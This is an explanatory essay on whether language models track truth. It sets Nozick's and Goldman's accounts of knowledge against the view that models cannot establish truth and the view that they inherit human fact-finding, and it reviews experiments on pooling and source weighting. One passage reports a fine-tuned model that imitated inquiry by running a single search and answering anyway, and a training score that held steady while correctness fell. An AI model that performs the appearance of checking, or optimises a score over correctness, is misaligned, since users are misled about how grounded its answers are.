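# True sentences and truth-tracking in language models

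## What separates a true sentence from a way of finding the truth

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Chatbots run on such models, and many of their answers to factual questions are true. Researchers disagree about whether a model has any way to find out whether its answers are true. Some hold that it has none. Others hold that it inherits the results of people's earlier fact finding, or that fact finding belongs to a larger system in which a model works with search engines, instruments and checkers. The dispute involves an old problem in the theory of knowledge about how being right differs from knowing.

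Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" to show the difference between a true sentence and a way of finding the truth. A laboratory can produce the sentence using a calibrated assay, a chemical test that staff have checked against known standards. The instrument gives a reading, a log records its calibration, a database stores the result, and a clinician makes the statement. A text generator can produce the same sentence because numbers of that size are common in laboratory reports. If the sample does contain 3.2 mg, both statements are true, and a reader couldn't tell from the words which one came from the assay. If the sample had contained 5.1 mg instead, the assay would have read close to 5.1, but the generator would still have printed 3.2.

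Bertrand Russell described a similar case in 1948. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, someone looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a decent reason for the belief, since clocks usually work, but most people would still say that the person does not know the time. The puzzle is much older than Russell. OpenStax's *Knowledge* retells a case from the Indian philosopher Dharmakīrti, in which a traveller sees a mirage of water in a valley where real water happens to lie underground.

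### What a language model trains on

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model acquires this skill in pretraining, the first phase of its training. A training program feeds it existing text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in the text. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. If the text includes a laboratory report with the sentence about lead, the penalty at the number shrinks as the model gives "3.2" more probability, and the calculation does not involve the sample itself.

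Likely text and true text overlap a great deal. Most people who write about the capital of France say it is Paris, so a model that predicts their writing well will get the capital right. If most writers shared a mistake, the model would be rewarded just as much for predicting it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to training, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. It may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and Verma divides post-training into three kinds.

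In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by imitating text, in this case examples of good responses. In one of Verma's runs, the average penalty fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps, so the typical probability the model gave the next token in the examples rose from about 28% to about 74%. A model trained this way can produce text that looks like an inquiry without actually inquiring. Verma's team fine-tuned a model on thousands of traces in which a person searched, found the results thin, searched again and only then answered. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

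Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, each with a judgment of which answer people prefer. The judgment comes from a person or, more often, from a smaller model that predicts human preferences, so the model is trained to give answers that people approve of.

In the third kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose post-training ends with this method, using only prompts that allow an unambiguous automatic check. Correctness is part of the training target here, so today's models train on more than likely text. But the checks cover only what a program can verify, and the training score can fail to reflect correctness. In one of Verma's runs, the score held steady at 0.50 while the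 share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Nozick's conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test in 1981 that separates the working clock from the stopped one. As Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a reprint of that work, sets it out, a person S knows a proposition p when four things hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
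4. If p were true, S would believe it.

The last two conditions are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what would happen in situations close to the actual one. The first two require only that p is true and that S believes it. The fourth also requires S to go on believing p when small details of the situation change and p stays true. *The distinction applied to knowledge*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a fuller version in which the third and fourth conditions also hold the method fixed. For the clock, that means considering only what S would believe by looking at this clock, and ignoring the church bells.

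Here p is "it is noon". If S had walked past at ten to twelve, p would have been false, but the hands would still have pointed to twelve and S would have believed p, so the third condition fails. Whether the fourth holds depends on how the clock came to stop. If the hands could only have stopped at twelve, S believes p in every nearby case where p is true, and the fourth condition holds. If the clock could just as easily have stopped at 11:40, the fourth condition fails too.

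Nozick needed the fourth condition for cases that pass the third. In one, a man is floating in a tank, and psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. He would not believe this outside the tank, so the third condition holds. But the psychologists could have given him any belief, including that he was somewhere else.

It is an open question whether language models have beliefs, so the test's conditions can be restated in terms of what a model would output. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defends a similar approach, in which people can assess a model's output as a claim to knowledge without assuming that the model has a mind. For example, "Your package arrives Tuesday" is an unjustified assertion if the system that produced it had no access to tracking data, regardless of its internal processes.

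A bare model answers from its parameters alone, without search or tools. Suppose its training text ends in June, and in September someone asks it who the finance minister is. It names the person who held the office in June, and that person still holds it, so the answer is true. But the model would have given the same name if the minister had resigned in July, so the third condition fails, as it did for the clock.

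*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) formally represents the predictor as a policy π that responds to a query q without taking the state of the world, w, as an input. If w changes and q stays the same, the policy is unaffected. Reynolds likewise holds that a change in a fact after training cannot affect the output unless the model gets a live source of correction.

The third condition does seem to hold for facts that were settled before training ended, by way of the written record. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Had it landed in August, newspapers and histories would have reported that date, the training text would have included it, and the model would very probably give it too. How well the fourth condition holds also depends on the written record. Nozick discusses a case from Gilbert Harman in which newspapers correctly report the killing of a dictator and then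 all falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and still believes the truth, but does not know it, because the denials would have persuaded that reader like everyone else. A model whose training text happened to include the first report but none of the denials would be in much the same position.

So the test gives different verdicts on different answers from the same model. That is a reason to ask about truth-tracking claim by claim, where truth-tracking means arriving at a claim in such a way that, had the facts been different, the claim would have been different too. (Reynolds uses the term more loosely, for the patterned support that makes some successes likelier than others to survive checks and changed conditions.)

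The main objection to Nozick is that on his account a person can know something but not what plainly follows from it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, I could know that I have hands without knowing that I am not a handless brain in a vat, because in the vat I would still believe I was not in one. The third condition also doesn't help assess mathematical beliefs, because a true mathematical statement could not have been false.

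### How often a process is right

In another tradition, philosophers evaluate the whole process that produces a belief. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to yield true beliefs. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection are reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. Reliability comes in degrees, so the belief that one has just seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look at 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away. This view, called reliabilism, does not require the process to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

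A well-known difficulty with this account, which Goldman raised in the same paper, is that someone has to decide how broadly to describe the process. A stopped clock shows the right minute twice a day, in 2 minutes out of 1,440, so reading it is a very unreliable way to tell the time, although reading clocks in general is very reliable. The person who read the stopped clock did both. "Asking a language model" is as broad a description as "reading a clock", since it covers questions about European capitals and about yesterday's council vote.

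A model can also be reliable without tracking the truth. Suppose a bare model names the holders of a hundred public offices, and two of the offices have changed hands since its training ended. If it learned the old list perfectly, it gets 98 right. But it would have given the same 98 answers if those offices had changed hands too. A benchmark that counts correct answers measures something close to reliability, Goldman's property. To test for tracking, Nozick's property, an evaluator has to change the fact, or find one that has changed, and ask again.

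### What people rely on

Someone who wants to know how much lead is in a sample can use perception, testimony and records, as well as a sense of what such reports usually contain. A technician can look at the sample and read an instrument's display, a clinician can take the technician's word for the result, and a third person can check it in the records a month later.

People also sometimes remember where they learned something. A clinician who recalls that a figure came from a colleague's guess knows to discard it if the colleague turns out to be wrong. Goldman points out that even someone who has completely forgotten the evidence for a belief can still be justified in holding it, provided the evidence was good and memory preserved the belief faithfully. However, that person can no longer show why the belief is justified.

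A sense of uncertainty helps too. Goldman notes that hazy memories are right less often than distinct ones, so someone who notices that a memory is hazy has a reason to check it. Institutions such as laboratories with error-reporting rules, courts of appeal and journals that print corrections also catch mistakes that individuals miss.

These resources are more useful together. Reynolds gives the example of fever, a concept people developed over time by checking feelings of heat, thermometer readings, calibration standards and estimates of normal body temperature against one another and correcting them. But a correction has to reach someone who acts on it. In another of Reynolds's examples, a monitor correctly warns that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores the warning, so the thermometer keeps giving wrong temperatures.

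### Three capacities

Asking whether a language model can "know" things conflates at least three abilities. Fact finding is getting information from the world or from records of it. Building an evidence chain is moving from an observation or record to a claim in steps, where each step supports the next and actually leads to it. Admitting ignorance is recognising that one lacks the information, and saying so or declining to answer.

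A thermometer registers the temperature of the room, but its reading comes with no reasons, and it may keep displaying a figure after it has broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a human counterpart imagined by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, suddenly believes that the President is in New York, but he has no evidence for this or that he is clairvoyant. BonJour thought the belief unjustified. Reliabilists have answered in several ways, but nobody disputes that Norman is right and cannot say why.

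An accountant who has only somebody else's ledger can build an evidence chain without finding any facts about the business. Each total follows from the entries, and if the entries are false, careful arithmetic will still give a false total. A model with a laboratory report pasted into its prompt is in a similar position, because someone else obtained the reading. The words "actually leads to it" in the definition exclude arguments that played no part in producing the belief. The same encyclopedia describes Arthur, who justifiably believes two things from which a third follows, but believes the third out of wishful thinking. Arthur could recite a good argument for the third belief, but that argument is not his evidence chain because it isn't how he came to believe it.

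A clerk who sees only which result envelopes have come back from the laboratory can correctly say that there is no result yet for sample 14, but could not measure lead or defend a reading. To admit ignorance in this way, the clerk needs to know which results have arrived. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would not be admitting ignorance, since it would give that reply even when it had the answer.

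Each ability therefore needs its own experiment. To test fact finding, a researcher changes the fact and sees whether the answer changes with it. To test an evidence chain, the researcher changes the evidence or one of the steps. To test ignorance, the researcher asks some questions the model has the information to answer and some it doesn't, and checks whether it answers the first kind and declines the second.

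## The view that language models have no means of establishing truth

Some researchers hold that language models cannot find facts, base claims on evidence or recognise when they lack information. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, explains the view with an imaginary doctor in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. The doctor has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds, but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations might be persuasive, but a patient who learned what they were based on would no longer trust them in the same way.

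Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) set out this view at length in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They object to how models produce text, though they accept that the text is useful and that leading systems now routinely pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

### Generation as a random walk

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Each point is a token, and each arrow has a probability of moving from one token to another. Each step is a random draw from P(· | c), the model's probability distribution over the next token given the text so far, c.

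Suppose that after "The sample contains" the model gives "3.2" a probability of 0.4 and "5.1" a probability of 0.1. The program will print 3.2 four times as often as 5.1, however much lead the sample contains. Engineers can change this ratio, for example to 16 to 1 by lowering a setting called temperature from 1 to 0.5, but no such setting makes the output depend on the amount of lead in the sample.

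The three authors therefore see "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", which both come from the same distribution. They conclude that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods stated without due qualification, are the expected output of such a system. Its statements are true when likely text happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains its output. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, which on this account makes it more fluent but doesn't improve its access to the world.

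In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) share the worry about fluent text but consider the random walk too crude a description of a language model. A random walk suggests fixed probabilities of moving from one word to the next, whereas a model computes the probabilities for each word from the whole context, through many layers.

The description also fits too many systems. A program could look up every question in an accurate, current reference work and give the first token of the correct answer a probability of 1. Its output would be a walk on the same graph, because it also assigns a probability to each next token given the text so far. Any connection to the truth would lie in how a system arrives at its probabilities, which the graph doesn't show.

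### The octopus and the bullshitter

Two earlier arguments reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. In *Climbing towards NLU* [natural language understanding] (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them.

Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with an octopus. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts B off and replies to A in B's place. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts two situations meant to expose the octopus. In one, A builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. In the other, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed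 a couple of sticks and wants advice. They expected the octopus to fail because it had no experience of coconuts or bears. In the analogy, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains it in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, the octopus stands for a model such as GPT-4, and hard enough questions would show how shallow its understanding is.

Part of this conclusion follows from the definition of meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding words requires connecting them to intentions, a system that handles only the words lacks understanding by definition. The rest is a prediction that conversation would expose the octopus as an impostor. Quattrociocchi and colleagues no longer rely on that prediction, since they grant that models pass the Turing test. Bender and Koller also defined a language model as a system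 trained only to predict strings of text, which excludes today's assistants because they are later trained using people's preferences and automatic checks.

The other argument borrows a concept from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, from a bullshitter, who misrepresents what he is up to and may even say something true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the concept to ChatGPT and distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise. They argue that the output of language models is at least soft bullshit, because these programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth". They add that the choice of word matters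 because the way a technology is described guides policymakers and the public. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying Frankfurt's partly moral category to a program.

Even if a language model is indifferent to truth, its output may still track the truth. A thermometer has no concern for truth, but its reading changes with the temperature. A person's indifference to truth is good evidence that they haven't checked their claims, but with a machine, researchers have to test separately whether the output depends on the facts.

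### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages and compare each with a language model's processing. They call the points where the two diverge "epistemological fault lines".

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation, with its agents and threats | Split a string into tokens |
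| Experience | Use remembered events, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would otherwise have happened | Rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and errors, and can suspend judgment | Have no such monitor and must produce an output |
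| Value | Commit themselves and live with the consequences | Predict probable words, with nothing at stake |

Some of their examples are concrete. A person who hears "say that again and see what happens" recognizes the threat from the speaker's tone, but a model reading a transcript may treat the sentence as neutral. A program that splits text into tokens can turn "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". They also cite experiments in which models did substantially worse on unseen or hypothetical causal relations. These experiments are better evidence than the random walk because they show what models did with unfamiliar relations.

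Only some of the fault lines bear on truth. Motivation and value concern whether a model cares about being right and can answer for its mistakes, so they leave the same gap as the bullshit argument. Grounding and metacognition matter more, because they concern where a model's information comes from and whether the model can detect that the information is missing.

Cabitza and Colombo argue that the comparison is uneven because it sets a person with a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions against a bare model, without the search tools, users and reviewers that surround it in practice. People on their own also mistake correlations for causes, misjudge their confidence and fail to suspend judgment when they should. Much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and review. Astronomers find facts with telescopes, although a telescope doesn't perceive anything. Cabitza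 and Colombo think that the whole practice in which people use a model determines whether its output deserves belief, but they do not conclude that the model is a knower like a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already considered such additions and replied that connecting a model to documents makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing".

Another reply is that metacognition in people and models differs only in degree. Any reasoner with limited evidence must decide, based on its confidence, whether to act, check or hold back. A doctor may start treatment when fairly sure of a diagnosis and order another test when less sure. A program can follow the same kind of rule, such as answering only when its confidence is at least 0.8. On this view, people and models differ in how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. Models become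 calibrated through statistical patterns, whereas people 	do so through the consequences of their mistakes.

The reply shows that being a machine doesn't prevent a system from withholding an answer. But a threshold for answering is easy to program, and it helps only if the score compared with it correlates with the answer being correct.

*The Polite Liar* raises another difficulty, that calibration is not humility. A model might give 60% confidence to its answer about when the steam engine was invented. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model is well calibrated, but it may still state the date flatly to a user who never sees the 60%. This objection concerns what the model communicates and grants that it could have an accurate signal of uncertainty to communicate, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny.

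### Epistemia and the people who use models

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition "epistemia", in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation. The user has an answer and feels informed without having judged it. Epistemia does not depend on how often the model errs, so a user who accepts a correct answer without evaluating it is in the same condition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, because they think a language model has no mechanism for forming or revising beliefs and so could not deserve that kind of trust.

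The concept combines the claim that models cannot evaluate what they produce with the claim that users stop evaluating it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the claim about users in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

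The researchers wanted the model's advice to be wrong, so they picked details that people rarely write about online, and the model got them wrong almost every time. For example, it said that Monica drives a Fiat 500 in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. From Study 1b onwards, participants saw recorded wrong answers, so that every request for advice got a response. The researchers counted a blank or an "I don't know" as declining to answer, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

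| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 in both rows | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 in both rows | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 in both rows | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3%, among 310 people, is the largest of the five, but every experiment shows a steep drop. In Study 4, participants saw the model's answer whether or not they wanted it, and the result was much the same.

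Without payment, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right. Participants' average confidence, which only Study 2 measured, was 75.9 out of 100 with the model and 29.6 without it.

The paid participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. In Study 4, those who saw the model's answers got 14% right and declined 7%, so they lost about 6.5 cents a question. Participants who didn't see them lost less than a cent. Payment helped a little. In Studies 2 and 3, where participants had to request the advice, paid participants requested it less often, and in all three paid studies more of their answers were correct.

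Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who delegate a judgment to a model may inherit its failure to suspend judgment. Their experiments were not designed to test this, because no group had an adviser that declined when it lacked the answer, and no group received the same wrong answers from a person. The effect could therefore come from any confident advice. The experiments also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right.

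### Six models rate the news

Supporting the claim about models requires evidence of how they reach their judgments. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for this evidence by having six models rate news outlets. They gave each model the text of an outlet's homepage, but no definition of reliability, and asked it to classify the outlet as reliable or unreliable and list keywords explaining its choice. They compared the results for 2,286 outlets with ratings from NewsGuard, whose expert reviewers score news sites by fixed criteria.

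The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. They also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extreme rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training text.

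The models were then given only the outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT's ratings therefore depended very little on the page, which counts against the idea that the page was the evidence for the rating. This doesn't make the ratings arbitrary, because what people have written about an outlet may reflect checks that somebody carried out.

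In a separate test, fifty volunteers and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not among the six models, judged 27 Italian outlets by the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The volunteers showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard. The Gemini system identified every unreliable outlet but wrongly rejected many reliable ones, and it rejected 77% of the outlets that the volunteers trusted.

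In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi describes the study as a comparison of 50 people with six models, and contrasts people's use of facts and experience with the models' use of language patterns. The study supports this contrast less strongly than the article suggests. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the Gemini system favoured transparent ownership, much as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers paid more attention to tone and writing style. Loru and colleagues attribute the shared preference for accuracy to deliberation in people and word associations in the model, but they observed neither process. They call the models' keywords indirect evidence and say that models "may rely" on such associations.

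### From the objective to the mechanism

The main argument for this view is that training rewards likely text, which can be false, so nothing in the trained model tracks the truth. But a training objective determines only which outputs score well, not how a model produces them.

Suppose the training text includes 10,000 of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, counting 123 + 456 and 456 + 123 separately. A model that had only memorised those 10,000 would do badly on the rest, while a model whose parameters carried out addition would get them all right. Both models learned by predicting the next token, so knowing the training objective isn't enough to tell them apart.

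*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". The fallacy is to argue that a system cannot have some capacity because it only does linear algebra or next-token prediction. To decide whether it has the capacity, researchers need evidence about its internal mechanisms and what it acquired in training. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) also rejects reducing models to next-token prediction, partly because users get jokes and advice from them. That reason is weaker, since a joke can be funny whatever process produced it.

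The training objective still matters, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces several weaknesses of language models to next-word prediction. But it also reports that models can handle rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places so that "hello" becomes "uryyb", and describes this as remarkable for systems trained that way, even though they make mistakes. The training affected the models' errors but did not prevent them from learning the procedure.

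*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) extends the point to models that use tools. GeneGPT, a model connected to genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without tools. A model can therefore use next-token prediction to search for facts, but the score measures the model and the databases together, so it is little evidence of what a model can do without tools.

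Training a model to predict text could even favour an internal signal that correlates with truth. The training text may contain both encyclopedia articles and hoaxes about the same vaccine. Distinguishing what careful writers say from what hoaxers say helps a model predict both, and this distinction matches the truth to the extent that the careful writers are right. Researchers can test whether such a signal has formed with experiments such as truth probes, which try to read the difference between true and false statements from a model's internal activity.

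Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the same inference about later training when they say that human feedback "merely adjusts statistical tendencies". Feedback does adjust them, but a tendency to give the correct answer is also statistical, so we have to look at what the adjusted tendencies depend on.

### Four testable claims

Without that inference, the view still includes four claims that experiments can test. The first is that nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. An internal signal would be evidence against this claim if it separated true from false statements on subjects the researchers had not used to find it, including true statements that are rare in text and false ones that are common.

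The second is that a model's reasons are only more text. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a model "cannot defend a judgment except by generating further statistically plausible text". If so, changing a stated reason or a source should not change the answer, unless the new wording happens to make another answer more likely.

They also hold that when a model prints "I'm not sure", the words are "linguistic constructions, not internal confidence signals". If this third claim is right, the confidence a model expresses in words will be unrelated to any internal signal that correlates with correct answers. A model could still sound appropriately cautious on some topics because people usually write cautiously about them, so a good test has to compare questions of the same kind and style.

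The fourth claim is that people can refrain from judging, while models "must predict". Taken literally, this is true but proves little, because the tokens a model must produce can be "I don't know". The claim is testable if it means that lacking information cannot cause a model to say so. It would be evidence against the claim if a model was asked for the birthplaces of many real and many invented composers, and it answered correctly for the real ones and declined to answer for the invented ones.

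## The view that language models inherit the results of human fact finding

Chemists have measured the lead in samples, and some of their results are in a bare model's training text. Researchers who hold the second view think a model's answers can be right because of work like this, even though the model did none of it. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, described a detailed version of the view in 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research.

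According to Evans, when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the written steps are more likely to cause the answer, though they sometimes don't. He suspects that a model that answers at once usually hasn't weighed any evidence. Instead, it gives the answer found in human texts such as Wikipedia, because pretraining and preference tuning gave those texts more influence.

Evans gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. He asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the theorem is false, and it immediately answered "No". He is confident that it had not evaluated the proof first. Many people can also state the theorem, though few of them have been through the proof. Evans thinks models state results without having checked the proof or evidence more often than people do, because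 they recall many more facts.

### Pooling human answers

In simplified terms, Evans thinks that a model has memorised an enormous amount of text, and a question brings up the relevant parts. Fine-tuning for truthfulness gives more weight to text resembling the sources that led to true answers. The model then combines what it retrieved, in something like an average or a majority vote, and may adjust the result with some internal reasoning. Evans thinks this reasoning probably can't correct the answer if everything retrieved is wrong or irrelevant.

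Evans compares the process to pooling forecasts. Suppose three people guess that a jar of 100 beans holds 70, 90 and 135. Their average is about 98, which is closer than any of the guesses. If all three had guessed 30 too high, the average would also be 30 too high. Evans describes such methods as mostly "Garbage In, Garbage Out", but he also thinks they show why it is misleading to call a model a parrot, since a parrot copies one speaker, while a pooled answer can be better than almost every answer that went into it.

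Evans calls the essay his "quick takes", reports no new experiments and says his account of how models answer questions is speculative. He also doubts the simplest version of that account, in which a model gives the answer most common in its training documents, with more weight on documents similar to the question. Models can solve elementary maths problems they have never seen without writing out any steps, so they must do some reasoning beyond this weighted count. That reasoning was weak in 2024, when GPT-4 struggled to decide which of two famous people was born first if their birth years were close.

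The evidence for pooling is better in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in games that people had played online. A model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below played at a rating of about 1500, as did one trained only on games by players rated up to 1300.

The models outplayed the players they learned from only at a very low temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely output. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1 it errs as often as the players do, but near zero it almost always plays the best move. If the 60% had all made the same mistake, a low temperature would make the model repeat that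 mistake almost every time. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the advantage depends on varied data. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly tested the difference between scattered and shared errors. The training text contained 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the combined probability it gave to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

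When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, no model favoured the correct ones, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, where the 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6%.

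The result depends heavily on the test. Researchers often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, and in that comparison the same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time. But a model can pass this test without any preference for truth. If the correct answer appears 50% of the time and ten different errors appear 5% of the time each, a model that copies these frequencies will favor the correct answer in every comparison.

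### Corrections against the facts

Pooling removes mistakes that differ from person to person. To avoid mistakes that people share, a model depends on someone having found and fixed them, and on the effects of those corrections lasting through the selection of training text and the training itself. The corrections' effect on the model is inherited correction, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability.

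Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it in 1994. If they had failed, reference books might still call the theorem a conjecture, and a model trained on them probably would too. The model's answer therefore depends on what mathematicians found when they checked the proof, although the model did not check it itself.

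Reynolds points out that training on human text is not enough for a model to inherit the results of fact finding. Dense propaganda can leave traces in a model as persistent as those left by a scientific literature based on measurement. Propagandists also correct their texts, but to please an audience or follow a party line. If a country's newspapers reported a record harvest every year because editors rewrote any article that mentioned a shortage, the output of a model trained on them would describe a record harvest whether or not the crops had failed. The newspapers' almost perfect agreement would not be evidence about the harvest.

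So it matters a lot whether training can teach a model to give some sources more weight than others. Evans's account assumes that it can.

### Experiments on source weighting

An early experiment suggested that models learn this. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Questions and answers used only the alias, so a question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each definition also carried one of two random strings, which served as source names. Definitions from the reliable source always matched the answers, and those from the unreliable source never did.

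The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions and answers to show which definitions were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source. It had learned to take in more from that source without being told which one to trust.

The effect was small, the data were artificial, and the researchers had no conclusive explanation for it. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did best with definitions from a third source it had never encountered. This is particularly puzzling because a model that had simply learned to give more weight to the reliable source should have done best with that source's definitions.

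Several later papers added labels to ordinary training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learn more efficiently when each document comes with its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The paper leaves open whether the model learns which sites are rich in knowledge or just uses the labels to group similar documents. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, but labels giving each document's quality brought no such gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then found that quality labels do help if they are fine-grained enough. All three papers measured how fast or how well models learned, but didn't test which source a model follows when two disagree.

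Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn about groups of sources. Accurate writers may share features, such as a formal style, and a model could use these to form a "truthful persona" that covers many subjects. To test this, they fine-tuned the Alpaca model on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then asked it 164 questions about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automatic judge's figure to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it.

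Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general. That could be a preference for accurate sources or a habit that suits this kind of test. Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, the rise was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

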